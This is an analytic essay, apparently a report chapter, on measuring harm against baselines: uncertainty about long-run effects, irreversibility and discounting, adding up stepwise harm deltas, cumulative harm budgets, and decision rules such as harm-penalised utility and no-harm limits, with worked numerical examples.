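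Lenman rejected this reply because it treats possibilities as equally likely merely because we know nothing about them, and such reasoning leads to contradictions elsewhere. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) thinks a restricted version of this reasoning is reasonable where the possibilities are symmetrical. This seems right for acts like helping someone across a road. But remote effects cancel only in the average, not in gross harm, which counts losses and ignores gains. Mogensen and MacAskill's paralysis argument relies on a similar asymmetry.

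In Greaves's harder cases, we have reasons to expect lasting effects, but the reasons conflict. For example, giving out bednets saves children from malaria, which changes the size of the population. A larger population might speed up economic growth or put more strain on resources. We can't assume these possibilities cancel out, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other.

Suppose that a programme does 1 unit of good soon. In the long run, it does either 100 units of good, with probability p, or 100 units of damage. Its harm delta against never running it is

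0 − [1 + 100p − 100(1 − p)] = 99 − 200p

The expected difference is −1 if p is 0.5 and +1 if p is 0.49, and no one has evidence good enough to tell those probabilities apart. The near-term benefit, which may be the only part anyone has measured, hardly affects the result.

Cancelling also requires the expected value to exist. Suppose an act could have effects of size 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, alternately good and bad, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Each possibility contributes +1 or −1 to the average, and the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … does not converge. The harm delta is then undefined, unless the effects are limited in size.

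### Whether waiting helps

Comparing the programme with delaying it, rather than with never running it, can remove much of the uncertainty. Suppose that waiting a year reduces the near-term good from 1 to 0.9 and leaves the long-run effect unchanged.

| Baseline | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never run the programme | +19 | −1 | −21 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, run it anyway | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
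| Wait a year, learn the long-run effect, then choose | +59.4 | +49.5 | +39.5 |

In the second row, the long-run effect happens in both futures, so it cancels out of the difference. In the third, waiting is better for every value of p shown. The sign of the difference now depends on whether a year of research would reveal the long-run effect, which people can judge much better than they can predict the next thousand years.

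But comparing acting with delaying doesn't always help. If the long-run effect depended on *when* the programme ran, it would no longer drop out of the comparison, and its sign might be just as unclear for a one-year delay as for never acting. A delay also changes who will exist as thoroughly as never acting would, though effects of that kind are the most likely to cancel.

Another difficulty is that large stakes can favor waiting year after year. With p at 0.5, waiting is better if there is even a 1-in-500 chance that a year's research will settle the question. If the chance is the same next year, waiting will be better again, and children will go without bednets for as long as the question stays open. Delay therefore eases the problem when useful news is likely to arrive by a known date, but makes it worse when the chance of news is small and persistent.

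### Ranges of probabilities and worst cases

Someone who can't choose between 0.4 and 0.6 for p can still use the middle value, 0.5. This gives a definite harm delta of −1, and anyone who consistently uses single probabilities can rank every option. But −1 looks like a finding, even though changing p by one percentage point would reverse it.

Greaves also discusses the alternative of keeping the whole set of probabilities that the evidence allows. The harm delta is then a range. Compared with never running the programme, the delta is between −21 and +19, so the evidence doesn't show whether the programme is harmful. Compared with waiting for research that would settle the question, it is between +39.5 and +59.4, so acting now is harmful whichever probability in the set is right.

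Both futures have to be evaluated with the same probability p before one is subtracted from the other. For values of p from 0.4 to 0.6, running the programme now is worth between −19 and +21, and running it next year is worth between −19.1 and +20.9. Subtracting one range from the other without matching the values of p would put the harm delta anywhere from −40.1 to +39.9. When p is matched, the harm delta is always −0.1 because, as in paired simulation, most of the uncertainty is common to both futures.

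Taking the worst figure in the range, as a more cautious analyst does, favours whichever course is the baseline. The programme's worst-case harm delta is +19 against never acting, so running it looks harmful. If running it is the baseline instead, cancelling has a worst-case harm delta of +21 and looks harmful too.

Judging each choice separately by its worst case can also lead someone to miss a guaranteed gain. The philosopher Adam Elga describes two bets on the same event. The first loses 10 if the event happens and wins 15 if it doesn't. The second wins 15 if the event happens and loses 10 if it doesn't, so taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But if the event's probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet has a worst-case expected loss of 5, so someone who judges them separately by their worst cases turns both down.

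Ranges like this also arise when estimating short-term harm. If 50% of patients in a trial survive without a treatment and 80% survive with it, the treatment could harm anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. The trial therefore can't show whether the treatment meets a regulator's limit of 10% harmed, and assuming the worst would keep it off the market. Recording which patients were frail before the trial could narrow the range, which would be more informative than assuming either extreme.

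## Adding up irreversible harm over time

A logging company fells a forest one stand at a time, and no single felling does much damage. To find the total harm, we have to add up the harm deltas of many decisions, some of which cause permanent losses. We can easily make the mistake of counting such a loss as a new one every year, or of counting only its first year.

### Degrees of irreversibility

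In the strictest sense, a change is irreversible if no course of action leads back to some earlier state. When outcomes depend on chance, irreversibility is a matter of degree. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state, when the time taken to reach it doesn't matter, as the highest probability of ever getting there under any course of action. If the best breeding programme has a 30% chance of restoring a lost population, the reachability of the earlier state has fallen from 1 to 0.3.

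Restoration may also be possible but too expensive. Suppose leaving a lake polluted would cost a town 20 in total. Cleaning it up would take three years, during which the town would lose about 3. If the clean-up costs 8, the town should pay for it, and the harm is 11 instead of 20. If it costs more than 17, the town does better to leave the lake polluted, so the damage will be permanent even though it could be repaired.

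Somebody also has to notice the damage in time. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study AI agents that can take actions such as moving money. They define

recoverability = P(someone detects the harm in time) × P(someone repairs it, given detection)

and multiply the size of a loss by 1 minus its recoverability. If a bank detects 90% of mistaken payments in time and gets back 80% of those, recoverability is 0.72, and a mistaken payment of $100,000 causes an expected lasting loss of $28,000.

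An action can also remove an option without changing anything that people currently enjoy. Suppose the government ruins the only site for its dam. The harm delta is zero against doing nothing, because a government that never builds has no use for the site. It is 45 against delay, and 27 of that is the quasi-option value of learning before choosing. V0, the value of doing nothing from now on, therefore leaves out options that only the agent would have used.

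*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) ranks eleven categories of harm by irreversibility. Ecological harm comes first, because extinct species don't return, and financial harm comes last, because compensation or a new job can usually make up for it. Surprisingly, damage to infrastructure ranks above bodily harm, although a town can rebuild a bridge, while death is permanent. The categories are too broad to rank this way, since bodily harm includes both sprained ankles and deaths.

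### Permanent losses

A one-off loss of c costs c. If the loss instead recurs every year forever, and each year counts for γ times the year before, the total is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

A permanent harm of c a year adds up to c/(1 − γ), which is 20c when the discount factor γ is 0.95. If the polluted lake harms the town by 1 unit a year and never recovers, the total is 20 units. If a harm ends after n years, the total is c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which is 2.85c for three years, 10.2c for 14 and 19.9c for a century. At this discount factor, the total is therefore almost the same whether a forest takes a hundred years to grow back or never does.

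Suppose pollution permanently damages a lake, causing 1 unit of harm every year, with a discounted total of 20. An analyst can count all 20 in the year of the damage, or count 1 in that year and every year afterwards, and get the same total. Counting 20 every year gives a discounted total of 400.

### Why stepwise harms add up

The stepwise harm delta, V0(s) − Q0(s, a), compares an action with doing nothing from the present state onward. It ignores what the agent did earlier, so it may seem unsuited to measuring accumulated damage. In fact, the stepwise deltas add up exactly to the loss compared with never having acted. This follows from the performance difference lemma, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits Kakade and Langford's 2002 paper with one of the first statements of it. The lemma compares any two policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. If one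 of them is to do nothing, it gives

V0(s₀) − V(s₀) = E[sum over t of γᵗ × (V0(sₜ) − Q0(sₜ, aₜ))]

Here s₀ is the starting state and V(s₀) is the expected value of what the agent actually does. The left side is the harm delta of the agent's whole course of action compared with never acting. The right side is the sum of the agent's harm deltas at each step, discounted and averaged over the paths it may take.

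The proof, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) sets out, takes only a few lines. Let rₜ be the reward at step t, meaning whatever value arrives during that step. Taking an action and then doing nothing is worth that reward plus the discounted value of doing nothing from the next state, so each stepwise delta is on average

V0(sₜ) − rₜ − γV0(sₜ₊₁)

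Multiply each delta by γᵗ and add them up. The first delta subtracts γV0(s₁) and the second adds it back, and the same happens at every later step. After step m, what remains is

V0(s₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵐrₘ) − γᵐ⁺¹V0(sₘ₊₁)

The last term shrinks towards zero as m grows if γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded. On average, the sum in brackets becomes V(s₀), which completes the proof.

The surgeon's operation illustrates the lemma. Beginning it had a stepwise harm delta of +60, and finishing it carefully had one of −90. The sum is −30, which matches the patient ending up with a health of 90 instead of 60. The stepwise and inaction baselines give different values for single actions but the same total.

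Every delta must start from the state the agent has actually reached. Alice's and Eve's robberies each had a harm delta of 0 because each calculation assumed the other woman would rob Bob. If we treat the two as one agent and take the robberies in order, Alice's has a delta of 1, and Eve's has a delta of 0 because Bob has nothing left to steal.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) uses the lemma to show that if an agent's reward at each step is its advantage over a fixed reference policy, its total reward is the ordinary total minus a constant. Penalising an agent for its signed harm at each step therefore gives it the same incentives as rewarding it for value. The side-effect penalties described earlier create different incentives only because they use a stand-in for value or ignore gains.

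### Three totals for the same damage

Suppose a lake is worth 100 if a company leaves it alone. The company's first project lowers this to 90, restoration raises it to 95, and a second project lowers it to 70. Suppose also that there is no discounting and that the work brings no other rewards.

| Step | Value if left alone, before | Value if left alone, after | Stepwise harm delta | Shortfall from the original 100 |
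|---|---|---|---|---|
| First project | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Restoration | 90 | 95 | −5 | 5 |
| Second project | 95 | 70 | 25 | 30 |
| Sum | | | 30 | 45 |

The true loss is 30, the sum of the stepwise deltas. The last column adds up to 45 because it includes the first loss three times and the restoration twice. If the company then did nothing for ten more steps, the column's total would grow by 30 at each step, even though nothing more had happened to the lake.

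Counting only the positive deltas gives 35, because this leaves out the restoration. This total depends on how we divide the company's work into actions. If we counted the restoration and the second project as a single action, it would lower the value from 90 to 70, and the positive deltas would add up to 30. The signed total is 30 either way.

The signed total is also less sensitive to mistakes. If the value after the first project was really 80, the first delta should be 20 and the second −15, but their sum is still 5. Ignoring negative deltas prevents errors from cancelling like this. If 1,000 actions each have a true delta of 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the positive estimates will add up to about 400.

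With discounting, the harm delta is the earlier value minus the discounted later value. For example, a lake that provides 5 a year is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.95. If an action wastes this year's 5 but leaves the lake intact, the lake will still be worth 100 next year. The harm delta is 100 − 0.95 × 100 = 5, whereas subtracting without discounting would give 0.

### Why harms against delay don't add up

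Suppose we measure each action against waiting one step, and the agent makes the best choices afterwards in both cases. Let V\*(s) be the value of acting as well as possible from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the value of taking action a and making the best choices afterwards. If the reference policy is the best one, the lemma shows that the shortfall from the best course is the discounted sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a). Each of these differences has two parts:

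V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) = [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, wait)] + [Q\*(s, wait) − Q\*(s, a)]

The first bracket is the cost of waiting one step, and the second is the harm delta against delay. Adding over the whole path gives

sum of harm deltas against delay = shortfall from the best course − sum of the costs of waiting

For the dam, with every figure discounted and averaged over good and bad news:

| Course | Shortfall from the best course | Sum of the costs of waiting | Sum of harm deltas against delay |
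|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 25 | 0 | +25 |
| Wait for the news, build if it is good | 0 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Keep waiting forever | 45 | 45 | 0 |

A government that keeps waiting does no harm at any step by this measure, because it always does what the delay baseline does. It still loses the whole 45, but none of that counts as harm because the baseline already includes the loss from each further wait. A delay baseline can show whether one decision is premature, but adding up its results doesn't measure how well a long series of decisions has gone.

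### Losses that can happen only once

Suppose that each of 1,000 acts has a 0.1% chance of wiping out a species. Adding the chances gives 100%, but the chance that the species dies out is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

The sum of the chances is the number of extinctions we would expect if the species could die out repeatedly, so it is close to the actual chance of extinction only while the total is small. For ten acts that each carry a 0.1% chance, the sum is 1% and the exact figure is 0.996%.

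The lemma already accounts for this. If the species is worth 100 and we ignore discounting, the first act has a harm delta of 0.1. The last act has a delta of 0.1 if the species is still alive (a 37% chance) and zero otherwise. Its expected delta is therefore about 0.037, and the 1,000 expected deltas add up to 63. An analyst gets 100 only by calculating every delta from the starting state.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) develops a theory of machine learning in which an agent tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The agent's payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying these payoffs gives the overall chance, even if the risks at different steps are related. For example, if a new pesticide has a 0.1%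 chance of wiping out a species on first contact and no chance of doing so later, using it 1,000 times carries a total risk of 0.1%. The total would be 63% if each use carried an independent 0.1% risk.

When harm is irreversible, it isn't enough for the average loss per step to approach zero, which is all that most theory about learning from mistakes requires. If the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on, the average chance per step approaches zero, but the agent has only a 1% chance of surviving 99 steps. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, its chance of survival always stays above 1/2. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total chance of catastrophe to approach that of a mentor it can ask for help.

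In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is provably almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The agent can succeed if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and if advice about one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards, since avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee a good result. Its agent mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. These guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a reckless mentor may be just as reckless.

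Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula, 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, for the chance that an AI agent takes at least one harmful action in T steps, where h is the chance at each step. Under this formula, doubling T less than doubles the overall chance. With h at 0.1%, for example, the chance is 39% after 500 steps and 63% after 1,000. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling T raises the chance more than proportionally if h is small, which contradicts their formula.

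Their warning against multiplying separate averages is sounder. They estimate expected harm by multiplying the chance of a harmful action, its severity and how much it can reach. An attack on the agent can increase all three at once. In their simulation, multiplying the separate averages gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, while the true average was $1,775. The parameters are invented, so the size of the gap means little, but the underestimate will occur wherever the three rise together.

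### Small harms and cumulative budgets

Khan and Prithula point out that individually minor harms can become severe when repeated across a population. A limit on each act doesn't prevent this. If a rule allows any harm delta below 1, it forbids a project with a delta of 36 but permits the same project in 40 stages of 0.9 each. Dividing the project doesn't change the sum of the stepwise deltas, so a limit on the running total would block the staged version too.

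A cumulative budget of this kind has to be set for whatever is at risk, such as a lake. If 40 companies each have a budget of 1 unit instead, they can together take 36 units from the lake without any company exceeding its own budget.

Natural thresholds make the accounting harder. Suppose a lake will collapse when it contains 1,000 barrels of waste. If everyone knows this and nobody plans to add more, the first 999 barrels each have a harm delta of zero, and the last has a delta equal to the lake's value. The sum is correct, but it assigns no harm to a company that dumped the first 999 barrels, even though the company used all the lake's safe capacity, which others might have wanted. If nobody knows the threshold, and any number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely, the first barrel already has a delta of a thousandth of the lake's value.

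For a loss that can happen only once, the budget should limit the total probability. To keep the chance of extinction below 1% over 1,000 equally risky acts, each act may carry a risk of only about 0.001%. Nagaraj and Lee's example limits the chance of an irreversible catastrophe to 0.1% per session, which would allow a 63% chance of one over 1,000 sessions. They recognise that an organisation has to justify such a limit by the number of sessions it runs.

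Annual budgets for harm suit damage that heals. If a lake can break down ten tonnes of a pollutant each year, an annual allowance of ten tonnes does no lasting harm. But if a law allows loggers to clear 1% of the remaining old forest each year, only 37% will be left after a century.

A running total of harm also depends on which harms it includes. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) describes an imaginary AI agent that compares every request with doing nothing and never chooses an option that its own scoring system rates as worse. If the system gives little weight to something people care about, every step can pass this test and still leave the community worse off. Suppose people care equally about dishonesty and the depletion of a shared resource, but the agent scores only dishonesty. A step that reduces dishonesty by 1 and increases depletion by 1.5 will pass, although it leaves the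 community 0.5 worse off. After 20 such steps, the community has lost 10. The paper shows that the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, even though the loss at each step is limited.

### When damage becomes normal

Ecologists use the term "shifting baselines" for the tendency of each generation to treat the nature it grew up with as normal. Suppose fishing reduces a stock by 3% a year. Over 50 years the stock falls by 78%, but two scientists who each work for 25 of those years will each see a decline of 53% from what they first knew.

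The stepwise inaction baseline changes in the same way, because it includes the damage from every earlier step. This doesn't distort the total, since the whole future loss from an action is added to the sum before it becomes part of the baseline.

The total comes out too low if the analyst counts losses year by year and then resets the baseline to the damaged state. Suppose a town loses 1 a year forever because of pollution, and after ten years people come to regard the polluted lake as normal. At a discount factor of 0.95, the total loss is 20, but the yearly comparisons record only about 8 because they stop counting after the tenth year. The default utility that Beckers and colleagues use could lead to this error, because it depends on what people can reasonably expect, and people who have lived beside a dirty lake for years may no longer expect a clean one.

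### Whether later benefits can make up for a permanent loss

The signed total counts all kinds of gains alike. In the lake example, the gain of 5 came from restoring the lake. If the company had instead given the town playground equipment worth 5, the total loss would still be 30, even though the lake would be in worse condition. Whether the playground makes up for part of the damage is an ethical question.

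Khan and Prithula compare how eleven ethical theories treat irreversible harm. On their reading of John Rawls's theory of justice, nothing can offset such harm, which matters especially when it falls on the least advantaged. Utilitarians would tolerate it for a large enough benefit. Theories based on duties or rights give reversibility little weight, because a wrong act remains wrong even if someone later repairs the damage. These one-sentence summaries simplify large traditions. A utilitarian, for instance, has reason to object to the size of the loss and the options that disappear with it, but not to irreversibility itself.

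Someone who rejects offsetting can still use the lemma, because it holds for any measure of value. An analyst can keep one account for the forest and another for money, and each will add up correctly. Nagaraj and Lee keep harms such as financial losses and data leaks separate for a similar reason, arguing that no defensible exchange rate exists between them. However, separate accounts don't show what to do when an action improves one and worsens another.

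Nagaraj and Lee also explain why a reserve can't protect against irreversible harm. A bank holds capital because money that arrives later can make up for money it loses now, but no reserve can retrieve leaked data. They claim to prove that only prevention works against irreversible harm, whatever an organisation spends on detection and repair. The proof assumes that reviewers can't block the irreversible action, but in the paper's earlier simulation they do block such actions, and enough review brings the risk below the limit. Nagaraj and Lee therefore show only that *repair* can't replace prevention, which is true almost by definition. Human review can prevent a catastrophe only if it takes place before the action.

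Even when offsetting is acceptable, V0 counts a benefit only once it is delivered. For example, a company that clears a forest may promise to replant it. Because V0 assumes that the company does nothing more, the clearing has its full harm delta immediately, and the replanting earns a negative delta only if and when the company does it.

### Discounting a loss that never ends

The value of a permanent loss depends more on the discount factor than on almost anything else. The table shows the cost of losing 1 a year forever, starting now or in 100 years:

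| Discount factor | Loss starts now | Loss starts in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.0003 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37 |

At 0.95, a permanent loss that starts in a century counts for less than losing the same thing for two months today.

Discounting can make the expected harm small even when extinction is certain. Suppose a species provides a value of 1 each year, and an industry that will operate indefinitely adds a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. The species is certain to die out eventually. But at a discount factor of 0.95, its value is 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.999), or about 19.6, compared with 20 without the industry, so the expected harm is less than 2% of the species' value. Someone who finds this unacceptable could set a separate limit on the total chance of extinction, although no constant yearly risk above zero could meet such a limit if it continued forever.

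Without discounting, any permanent loss is infinite, so losing a rare moss would be as bad as losing every forest on Earth. A more modest correction is to keep discounting but let the value of what is lost rise over time. If wild land becomes scarcer and each year of it is worth 2% more than the last, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year, with a discount factor of 0.95, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95 × 1.02), or about 32, compared with 20 if the value stayed constant.

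Lewis-Sandy's agent estimates harm over several timescales. It gives the longer ones no more weight than the shorter ones because distant forecasts are less certain, although an extinction doesn't become less certain with time. The agent ignores harm beyond the longest timescale, so it can approve a request whose damage arrives later. In the model, people discover the faults of one AI agent by comparing experiences with users of another. Once everybody uses the same agent, those comparisons stop, and nothing in the model can correct harm that appears afterwards. The model is a thought experiment without data from real users, and it assumes that shared resources never recover.

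## Decision rules that use the difference

Someone who has calculated the harm delta of every available action still needs a rule for choosing between them. The simplest rule is to take the action with the lowest delta. With a fixed baseline b, this means choosing a to minimise

E[value if b] − E[value if a]

The first term is the same for every action, so the baseline cancels and the rule recommends exactly what ordinary expected-value maximisation recommends.

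Giving the harm delta extra weight doesn't bring the baseline back. Suppose an agent subtracts λ times the delta from each action's expected value, where λ is positive. The score is

E[value if a] − λ(E[value if b] − E[value if a]) = (1 + λ)E[value if a] − λE[value if b]

and the last term is again the same for every action. Cutting the delta off at zero makes no difference either, because the score still rises whenever E[value if a] does. The baseline starts to matter when a rule gives extra weight to *gross* harm, sets a limit on harm, or constrains an agent that is pursuing something else, such as profit.

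### Harm-penalised utility

Richens and colleagues propose a rule of the first sort, which they call harm-penalised utility. An action's score is its expected utility minus λ times its gross harm. Since expected utility equals the baseline's utility plus gross benefit minus gross harm, the score is also

E[U_b] + gross benefit − (1 + λ) × gross harm

An agent that follows this rule accepts one more unit of harm only if it gets at least 1 + λ more units of benefit. When λ is zero, the agent gives harm no extra weight relative to benefit.

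In the example of two treatments that each save 80% of patients, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 scores higher for any positive weight λ. If treatment 2 is the only one available, a doctor who sets λ above 3 will treat nobody, because the treatment saves only four patients for each one it kills.

Under this rule, changing the baseline can change the ranking. With λ at 1, the dam gives these scores:

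| Course | Expected value | Score against doing nothing | Score against delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| Never start | 0 | 0 | −45 |
| Wait one period, then choose | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Waiting ranks first in both columns, but the other two options swap places. Never starting does no harm compared with doing nothing, but compared with delay it gives up a 50% chance of gaining 90.

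### Alice's assistant

Richens and colleagues also compare decision rules using Alice's $80 investment, which has an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can cancel the investment for a refund, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or multiply the investment by any number from 0 to 20.

A risk-averse assistant might maximise the expected return minus a weight times the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. With a weight of 0.004, leaving the investment alone scores 100 − 40 = 60, adding $10 scores 70, and cancelling scores 80, so the assistant cancels. It increases the investment at weights below about 0.0031 and cancels at higher weights, so it never chooses the extra $10. If it couldn't cancel, then at a weight of 0.01 it would halve the investment, which scores 25, even though the extra $10 would leave her better off whatever the market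 did.

An assistant that maximises harm-penalised utility never reduces or cancels the investment, because doing so lowers the average return and takes money from Alice whenever the market does well. But it can still take large risks. Multiplying the investment by 20 raises the expected return to $2,000 and has a gross harm of about $158, so the assistant prefers this to the safe $10 unless λ is above about 12. If the original investment would have lost Alice $100, the multiplied one loses her $2,000.

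The example also assumes that Alice cares only about her average return. If she were as risk-averse as the assistant, her utility function should include that, and she might prefer cancelling.

### What the theorems prove

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less gross harm. They prove (Theorem 2) that, for any positive λ, maximising harm-penalised utility never leads to a strictly harmful action, whatever the circumstances, the default action and the user's preferences. This is because the other action would score higher, so the agent would choose it instead.

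The next two theorems concern rules that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, and not on what would otherwise have happened. Richens and colleagues call these factual objectives. Expected utility is one, and so is a reward based on users' feedback about results. Both theorems assume that outcomes matter enough to the user that, for any two of the actions compared, the best result of one is better than the worst result of the other.

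- **Theorem 3.** If this holds for the default and one other action, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make maximising the user's expected utility strictly harmful.
- **Theorem 4.** If it holds for the default and two other actions, then for every factual objective there is some change that would make maximising it strictly harmful.

In the example of the two treatments, suppose a designer subtracts extra points for deaths after treatment 2, so that the system chooses treatment 1. Now suppose the drugs change, so that treatment 1 is the one that kills allergic patients and treatment 2 never kills anyone who would have lived. If both still save 80%, the frequencies of survival and death will be the same as before, and the system will still choose treatment 1, even after retraining.

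These results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, standard algorithms are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after changes in their environment, but the theorems show only that some change would have this effect, not that such a change is likely. In Theorem 3, the problem arises only from ties, because an agent that already maximises expected utility can be strictly harmful only if another action has the same expected utility and is less harmful. The wording of Theorem 4 also omits an exception, since an objective that always selects the default does no harm compared with the default.

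The theorems also don't show that a harm-averse agent could do better in practice, because they assume that it knows the true causal model. In the example, the survival rates are the same before and after the change, so an agent with only those rates couldn't tell which treatment was harming people. Theorem 2 also permits a great deal of harm if the benefits are large enough.

### Doses of aripiprazole

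Richens and colleagues apply their rule to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model based on the combined results of randomised trials. The model predicts how much a daily dose will reduce a patient's symptoms. A dose harms a patient if their symptoms would have improved more without the drug.

The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. The paper also reports that a lower dose can reduce gross harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%, and that a 0.2% reduction in the effect is enough to halve the harm. This is because, near the dose with the greatest average effect, the effect hardly changes with the dose while the harm still rises steeply.

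They also show how a risk-averse rule could go wrong here. In their hypothetical example, outcomes vary greatly among untreated patients, and higher doses reduce the variation. Because the rule favors less variation, it selects a higher dose that is less effective and more harmful than the dose with the greatest average effect.

This was an early demonstration on a single model, and it did not include testing the lower doses on patients. The size of the harm also depends on the model's assumption that the random noise in a patient's outcome is the same at every dose, so that it cancels out in a comparison between a dose and no dose. If the noise differed between doses, more patients would count as harmed, although the average effects would be the same. The weight of 100 is also a choice, which Richens and colleagues defend on the ground that medicine requires benefits to be much larger than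 harms.

Later work includes a rival definition of harm from Beckers and colleagues and Kallus's bounds on the share of people harmed. Richens and colleagues say the rival definition can't handle a continuous range of doses. Other researchers have since extended Kallus's bounds and used them to choose policies.

### Limits on harm

A rule can also forbid any action whose harm delta exceeds a set limit. The strictest such rule sets the limit at zero. An agent that maximises the value used to calculate the delta never breaks this rule if the baseline is one of its options, because its best option is at least as good as the baseline. The rule therefore matters mainly for agents with other aims.

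Suppose a company could build a factory that earns it 50 but harms the public by 5, or a cleaner one that earns it 30 and benefits the public by 4. If the baseline is no factory, the rule forbids the first design and the company builds the second. If the baseline is an old factory that harms the public by 8, the first design has a harm delta of −3, so the rule allows it.

A rule that forbids every option with a positive delta fails when the baseline is out of reach. For example, standard care would have brought a patient to a health of 90, but the surgeon has made a mistake that rules this out. She can finish the operation, which leaves the patient at 70, or stop, which leaves the patient at 0. Both options have positive deltas, so the rule forbids both and gives her no guidance. If she minimises the delta instead, she finishes the operation.

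A ban on all gross harm would be far stricter. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, doubts that an AI system could do anything under such a ban, since every action affects many later events, some of which will probably involve harm. He requires only that a safe system avoid "unduly" harming people, and leaves engineers, regulators and ethicists to decide what is undue.

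A decision rule can limit the share of people harmed. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning Under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, compare a policy that helps 50% of patients and harms 30% with one that helps 15% and harms none. The first has the better average effect (20 percentage points, compared with 15), but they think the second is clearly preferable if the aim is to avoid harm. Harm-penalised utility is also higher for the second policy whenever λ is above one-sixth.

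They argue that advertising systems neglect harm even more. Suppose 20% of users would buy a product with or without seeing an advertisement, 5% would buy it only if they saw one, and 10% only if they didn't. Showing everyone the advertisement reduces the share who buy from 30% to 25%, but an agency paid for each purchase that follows an advertisement would record a 25% success rate.

Li and colleagues work with an upper limit on the share harmed. Survival rates alone put this limit at the smaller of S_b (survival under the baseline) and 1 − S_a (deaths under treatment). They show that it falls to

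S_b × (1 − S_a)

if, among people with the same recorded traits, those who would do well untreated are no less likely than the rest to do well when treated. With survival rates of 50% and 80%, the limit falls from 20% to 10%. This would be just enough to satisfy a regulator who allows a treatment to harm 10% of patients. The assumption is reasonable where general health affects both outcomes. But it would be false for a drug that is dangerous mainly to people with strong immune systems, and the survival rates wouldn't reveal this.

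### Two limits at once

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, propose a rule for AI agents that rely on information saved in earlier sessions. In their example, an agent has a delivery address that it stored sixty days ago. It can reasonably use the address to send routine documents, but it should confirm it before sending something valuable. The agent may proceed only if

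expected loss ≤ the smaller of δ and κ, and P(loss > δ) ≤ ε

where δ is a limit on loss, κ is the cost of declining to act, and ε is a limit on the probability of harm. Otherwise, it declines. If declining is the baseline, the harm delta of proceeding is the expected loss minus κ, so part of the rule is a ban on positive harm deltas.

The two limits rule out different risks. Suppose δ is 5, κ is 3 and ε is 5%. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 is within the probability limit, but its expected loss of 10 is too high. A 40% chance of losing 6 has an acceptable expected loss of 2.4, but it exceeds the probability limit.

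The agent can also check its information before acting. Suppose the address has a 28% chance of being wrong. If a mistake with the documents would mean a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.56 and the agent sends them. If a mistake with a valuable item would mean a loss of 500, the expected loss is 140, so the agent shouldn't send the item yet. If a check that is right 99% of the time confirmed the address, the chance of error would fall to about 0.4% and the expected loss to just under 2. The check is therefore worth up to about 0.75 to the agent. If a mistake would mean a loss of 5,000, even a confirmed address would leave an expected loss of about 20, so the agent should decline without checking.

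Wang and colleagues built a system on this rule and tested it on simulated tasks with outdated memories. It allowed every safe action and none that the test classed as harmful at that point, and it spent 34% less on checks than a version that didn't adapt as results came in. However, it proceeded in only 44% of cases, and a broader measure of harm over the whole task was still 7%, compared with 69% for an agent that always proceeded. The limit ε applies to each action separately, so an agent that acts often also needs a cumulative limit.

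### The paralysis argument

Many people think that causing harm matters more than bringing about an equal benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, try to show that this view, together with ordinary facts about the future, implies that we should do almost nothing. Southan, in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, divides the argument into six assumptions:

1. Doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm to happen.
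2. The reason not to do harm is stronger than the reason to bring about an equal benefit.
3. Bringing about a benefit is no better than allowing an equal benefit to happen.
4. The moral importance of our actions depends mainly on their indirect effects over the long run.
5. We have no reason to think that the indirect effects of everyday actions do much more good than harm.
6. If we keep still, we allow the distant future to happen instead of bringing it about.

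The first assumption is the doctrine of doing and allowing. It explains why most people think it wrong to drive over one person to reach five others who are drowning, but permissible to leave one person to drown to save five. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that the doctrine isn't enough by itself, because driving over the one person also *brings about* a benefit to the five. The second assumption prevents that benefit from outweighing the harm.

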